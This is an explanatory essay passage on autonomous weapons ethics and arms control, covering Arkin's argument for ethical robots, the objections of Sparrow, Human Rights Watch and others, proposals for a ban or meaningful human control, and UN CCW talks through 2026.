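Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army funded, argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, Arkin wrote in *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, and engineers can build robots without these emotions. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. A frightened pilot may bomb people waving white flags because he suspects a trick, while a robot could fly lower and look again, risking only itself.

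Arkin also pointed to the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He blamed the disaster partly on people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which he thought robots need not share. He wanted robots to refuse unethical orders and to report crimes by the soldiers beside them. He said armies should not use robots if they could not follow the same laws as humans.

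Sparrow thought the plan to "program ethics" into a weapon was hopeless, because even an enemy tank, seemingly the easiest target, may have surrendered or just started towing a bus full of schoolchildren. Simpson and Müller were more hopeful. They expected machines to identify armoured vehicles by their heat and shape. But a tank looks much the same to a heat sensor after its crew has decided to surrender, so a machine would have to judge what the crew intends. Sparrow saw no sign that robots would manage this in the foreseeable future, though better machines could prove that prediction wrong.

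The lack of emotion is also less clearly an advantage than Arkin suggested. Human Rights Watch relayed a warning from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and his colleagues that machines without emotions would be more likely to carry out unlawful orders. In February 2015, the month Benedict retired, a *Bulletin* article warned that tyrants could turn autonomous weapons on their own people when human soldiers refused to obey (excerpted in Payne, 2015, *Stopping killer robots and other future threats*). Arkin's robots would be designed to refuse such orders too, but a tyrant's programmers could remove that feature.

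These objections concern how the machines would behave or what their owners would do with them. Human Rights Watch also objected to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines at all, calling it "a step too far". Speaking to governments in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2018) said that its ethical concerns "trump all". On this view, it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill the soldiers in the column even if it made fewer mistakes than any pilot.

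Suppose tests showed that a pilot mistakes surrender for attack once in a hundred times and a machine once in ten thousand. Arkin would have won his argument about the laws of war. The objection to delegation would be as strong as before, and so would Sparrow's objection, because even a rare wrongful death can leave no one responsible. Putting a human back in the loop would answer the people who object to delegation, but about a hundred times as many surrendering soldiers would die.

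That consequence makes the objection hard to defend without explaining what the wrong is. Sparrow suggested an explanation, borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that even in war anything we intentionally do to a person must treat him as a person, and a machine cannot do that. Simpson and Müller replied that what counts as disrespect depends partly on custom. Artillery also kills people whom the gunners never see, and few still think it dishonourable. They expect people to get used to killer robots, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines.

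The comparison with artillery is better than the one with checkouts, but neither quite answers the objection. A gunner still decides to fire at somebody. And if the wrong is that no human considered whether these men should die, it would still be wrong even if people got used to it. But anyone who takes this view should probably also condemn a landmine that killed only enemy soldiers, since nobody considers its victims individually either.

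Sparrow doubted that armies would keep a human in the loop for long. Enemies can attack the radio link to the operator, battles may become too fast for people to follow, and a submarine hunting far from home may have no link at all. He called the military's assurances a "politically expedient fiction". Gubrud's 2014 article in the *Bulletin* quoted a forecast of slower change, in which the human role would shrink from full command to partial command and then to oversight. Full autonomy has taken longer than Sparrow's remarks might suggest. Drones were a defining weapon in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan by January 2026, when Bateman and Feldstein asked in *Every War Is Now a Drone War* why full autonomy had still not appeared.

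## International limits on autonomous weapons

Searches found no call by Benedict for a treaty, ban or pause on autonomous weapons or armed drones, and no link between her and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She did discuss international control in the nuclear context. In a 2016 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, she said the atomic scientists had campaigned for international control of nuclear energy and thought nobody would be safe without it. She seemed to admire the practical sense of one of them, Leo Szilard, who set up a lobby to help elect senators who would vote for arms treaties.

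Benedict's interest in Szilard's methods does not show that she also wanted a treaty on killer robots, though she may have. In 2025, after a discussion of AI, Mecklin asked her what the Bulletin should do over the next five to ten years. She wanted American high schools and colleges to teach about nuclear weapons. She said young people knew little about them, partly because nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are state secrets.

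### The campaign and the first talks

*Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013. The next month, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked each state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using such weapons until countries had agreed on rules for them. A government can declare or end a moratorium without other countries' agreement.

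The Campaign wanted a narrower ban than its name suggests, targeting work aimed at fully autonomous weapons. *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (Ethik und Militär, 2014) explained that the coalition did not oppose military robots, or even necessarily more autonomy in weapons, and did not want to hold back civilian research.

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Ninety states attended a second informal meeting in April 2015, according to Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Only Israel and the United States openly kept the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Canada, France, Japan and Britain said they had no plans to acquire them. The third meeting, in April 2016, ended with a recommendation to set up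 a formal group of government experts. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, Gubrud called this the next step towards negotiating "something", because the states had not said what they were aiming for.

### Gubrud's case for a ban

Gubrud had made his aim clear in the Bulletin while Benedict was its publisher. In September 2013 he criticised the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which he thought only looked cautious. The policy still let the Pentagon fund, test, buy and use technology that could kill without a human making the decision. His article "Stopping killer robots" followed in January 2014.

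Gubrud was at least as worried about autonomous weapons being effective as about the problem many opponents raised, that the machines would fight badly and hit the wrong people. He reasoned that because the weapons could be militarily potent, no major power would want a rival to have them first, which made them a great threat to peace. He thought the arguments for building robots repeated the claims that had driven the Cold War. In a 2013 conference abstract, he had written that a robot arms race was already under way, that America's use of drones and robots since 2001 had led to it, and that it had severe implications for nuclear arms control.

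If the weapons are that useful, the major powers will not give them up on their own. Gubrud therefore thought only substantial pressure from civil society would make them consider a ban. He had some hope of this because public opinion was strongly against killer robots.

He also thought a ban would need no new moral principle. He wrote that human control, human responsibility, dignity and sovereignty already "fit naturally into the traditional law of war" and that they imply strict limits on autonomy. He urged campaigners to stress that the weapons offend the principles of humanity and the public conscience. Both phrases come from the Martens Clause, a provision of international humanitarian law that gives people minimum protection where no specific treaty applies. Human Rights Watch later used the clause as the basis of a full case for a ban.

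Gubrud (2012), in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, had already proposed a core rule for the treaty, that "machines shall not decide to kill". Better software would not make this rule obsolete. But it does not cover everything that worried him. Two countries could race to build robots that sink each other's unmanned submarines without any machine deciding to kill anybody. Stopping that race would take a broader ban, which the appeal to humanity does much less to justify.

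### Whether a ban can be defined and checked

In July 2015, researchers in AI and robotics published an open letter proposing a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that people do not meaningfully control. A week later, Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* reported about 1,500 signatories. The letter prompted a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists roundtable, *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, which ran from November 2015, nine months after Benedict retired, to early 2016. Its three participants wrote three essays each. Heather Roff, from the United States, wanted both a ban and regulation. Monika Chansoria, from India, and Paulo Santos, from Brazil, wanted regulation without a ban.

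A ban has to define which weapons it covers, because militaries already had weapons that fire by themselves. Chansoria (2015) pointed to the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, and to Germany's Mantis, which detects and shoots down incoming projectiles. The ban proposed in the letter exempted these systems because they are defensive.

Roff thought her colleagues had the same problem, since they never said what they would regulate. Under both the Pentagon's definition and the usual one, an autonomous weapon "selects" its own targets. Roff observed that if "selects" only means "senses", then torpedoes and sea mines are autonomous, which no army would accept. She called a weapon automatic if a programmer gives it a radar signature to look for, because a person has then selected the target. Her own test was whether a weapon could learn. She would ban weapons that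 can learn and change their intermediate goals during a mission, and regulate the rest.

Roff's test separates a sea mine from a robot soldier, but it classifies some of the weapons that alarmed people most as automatic rather than autonomous. The letter's example was an armed quadcopter that finds and kills people who meet preset criteria. If its software is fixed, the quadcopter is automatic under Roff's test. Stuxnet would be too, because its makers programmed it to look for particular controllers.

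In 2017 the Netherlands proposed a definition that would cover the quadcopter. It applied to weapons that select and engage "targets matching certain predefined criteria", according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site. But it also required that a person launch the weapon understanding that nobody could stop the attack afterwards, so a manufacturer might avoid the definition by adding an off switch. The government experts did not agree on this definition or any other.

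Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban. Ethics & International Affairs, reporting on the 2016 talks, noted that a piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous one would differ in software, not casing. Santos made a similar point about remote controls, which can look the same whether a person or a program chooses the targets. He also thought that any laboratory for intelligent robotics could build a crude autonomous weapon within weeks that tracked and fired at anything that moved, though stairs would stop it. A ban would drive such work underground, where nobody could regulate it.

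As a partial answer, Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann suggested that states could give cryptographic proof that an accountable person controlled each weapon. For example, an army might record every operator's decision and hand over a digital fingerprint of the record, so that inspectors could later tell if anyone had altered it. This could help settle what happened in a particular attack, but it would not reveal a weapon that a state had never declared.

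Roff answered that bans have worked before. States outlawed blinding lasers before anyone used them in war, and they outlawed chemical weapons with the help of scientists and the chemical industry. Blinding lasers are a poor precedent because armies had little use for them, and autonomous weapons will be much harder to give up if Gubrud was right that they could be potent. Chemical weapons are a better precedent because armies had used them on a large scale.

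### Whether a ban would cost civilian lives

Some opponents of a ban object that it might outlaw weapons that would spare civilians, as Arkin hoped they would. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) compared autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which might reduce deaths on the road. Project Ploughshares' *Where does the world stand on killer robots?* reports that the American government has made the same argument at UN meetings and that Australia agreed.

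Chansoria argued at greatest length that a ban would be a mistake if a future machine could stop terrorists with little harm to bystanders. Terrorist violence had killed nearly 21,000 Indian civilians and security personnel since 1988, and she thought that failing to consider autonomous weapons ignored such victims. She also borrowed examples from Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. An autonomous weapon might attack tanks in a remote desert, or hunt submarines far from shipping lanes, with almost no risk to civilians.

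Roff replied that terrorists do not wear uniforms. She quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who had said that "combatant" is "not a visual category", so a machine would have to understand what people were doing, not only what they looked like. Santos countered that some software might already match faces better than people can. Face matching would help a machine find a named suspect, but not determine whether a stranger was carrying a rifle to defend his house. Santos himself objected to using the machines on suspects, because killing people without a trial would be state assassination.

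Groves's examples are convincing, but they do not help Chansoria's main case. Such weapons are safe to use in the desert and the deep sea because no civilians are there, whereas terrorists hide among civilians. The examples would support a ban with exceptions for places without civilians. Roff also worried about waiting for better machines, because armies would have weapons with some intelligence and little judgement before they had weapons with good judgement, and civilians would have to live through that period.

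### Requiring human control

A second proposal is to require *meaningful human control*, which means that a person must understand and direct each use of force, not merely start the machine. Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36 coined the phrase, according to Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. The proposal focuses on the person rather than the machine, so negotiators can make progress without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. It is compatible with a ban, and Human Rights Watch (2015) wanted a treaty that included both.

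"Meaningful" human control could mean almost anything. With Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, an operator must quickly decide whether to fire. A few seconds may be enough to judge a rocket, but not a man in a crowd. An operator who approves every suggestion on the screen is in the loop, but might still have no idea what he is attacking.

Negotiators could spell out the standard. A treaty might require the operator to know what and where the target is, to have time to check, and to be able to call off the attack. The laws of war already depend on vague words. They forbid "excessive" harm to civilians without giving a number, and lawyers and armies have worked out over time what that rules out. Still, the phrase is probably popular partly because it is vague. Gubrud noticed that many governments at the CCW had endorsed human control as a principle while the talks still had no definite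 goal.

Santos had signed the open letter, but when he reread it, he thought it implied that killing large numbers of people was acceptable as long as humans chose the targets. Humans had also chosen the target at Hiroshima. This is a fair warning against treating human control as sufficient. But the laws of war would still apply to the person in control, so requiring human control would not legalize any attack that is illegal now.

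### Relying on existing law

Britain took a third position, that no new treaty was necessary. Chansoria quoted its Foreign Office as saying that international humanitarian law "already provides sufficient regulation for this area". That law applies now, and states can follow it without first defining autonomy. For example, states that have joined a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must review whether each new weapon would be legal to use.

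Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) objected that this law mostly covers how armies use weapons. A treaty could also forbid developing and producing autonomous weapons, which would keep them from governments and armed groups that care little about the law. It might also stop an arms race before it went too far.

Enforcement is weak as well. In a national review, a government judges its own weapon, usually in private. Santos doubted that the world would learn of every case in which an autonomous weapon killed innocent people, given how secretive the United States had been about its drones. But he thought existing law could be made strong enough if it held whoever ordered the weapon's use responsible and never accepted "system failure" as an excuse. Like Sparrow's strict liability, this answer to the responsibility gap could hold an officer responsible who had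 done nothing wrong.

Supporters of existing law can fairly reply that a ban would also depend on governments to enforce it. The main difference is that a state would break a ban as soon as it built the weapon, while under existing law outsiders may have no grounds for complaint until the weapon kills someone.

### Geneva since 2017

The group of government experts first met in 2017. The United States and Russia thought it was too soon to negotiate controls on weapons that did not yet exist. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In 2018, the group could recommend only more talks because of opposition from the United States, Russia and a few others, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* reported.

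By 2026 opinion had shifted considerably. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Before the November meeting of the CCW, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them.

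The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported that the Americans and Russians both wanted more freedom to develop such weapons. Advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats spent hours on the last night arguing over a few words.

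When the talks ended early on 21 November, states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the talks, called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The agreement goes further than the 2018 recommendation because the experts must now develop rules by a set date. But the states that blocked a binding treaty in 2026 could still do so in 2028.

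Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare for negotiations outside the CCW, so that no single country could veto a treaty. Supporters of nuclear disarmament took this route in 2017, when 122 countries voted for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part. The 100 or so countries that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could probably get a stronger treaty the same way, but the United States, Russia and Israel might stay out of it.
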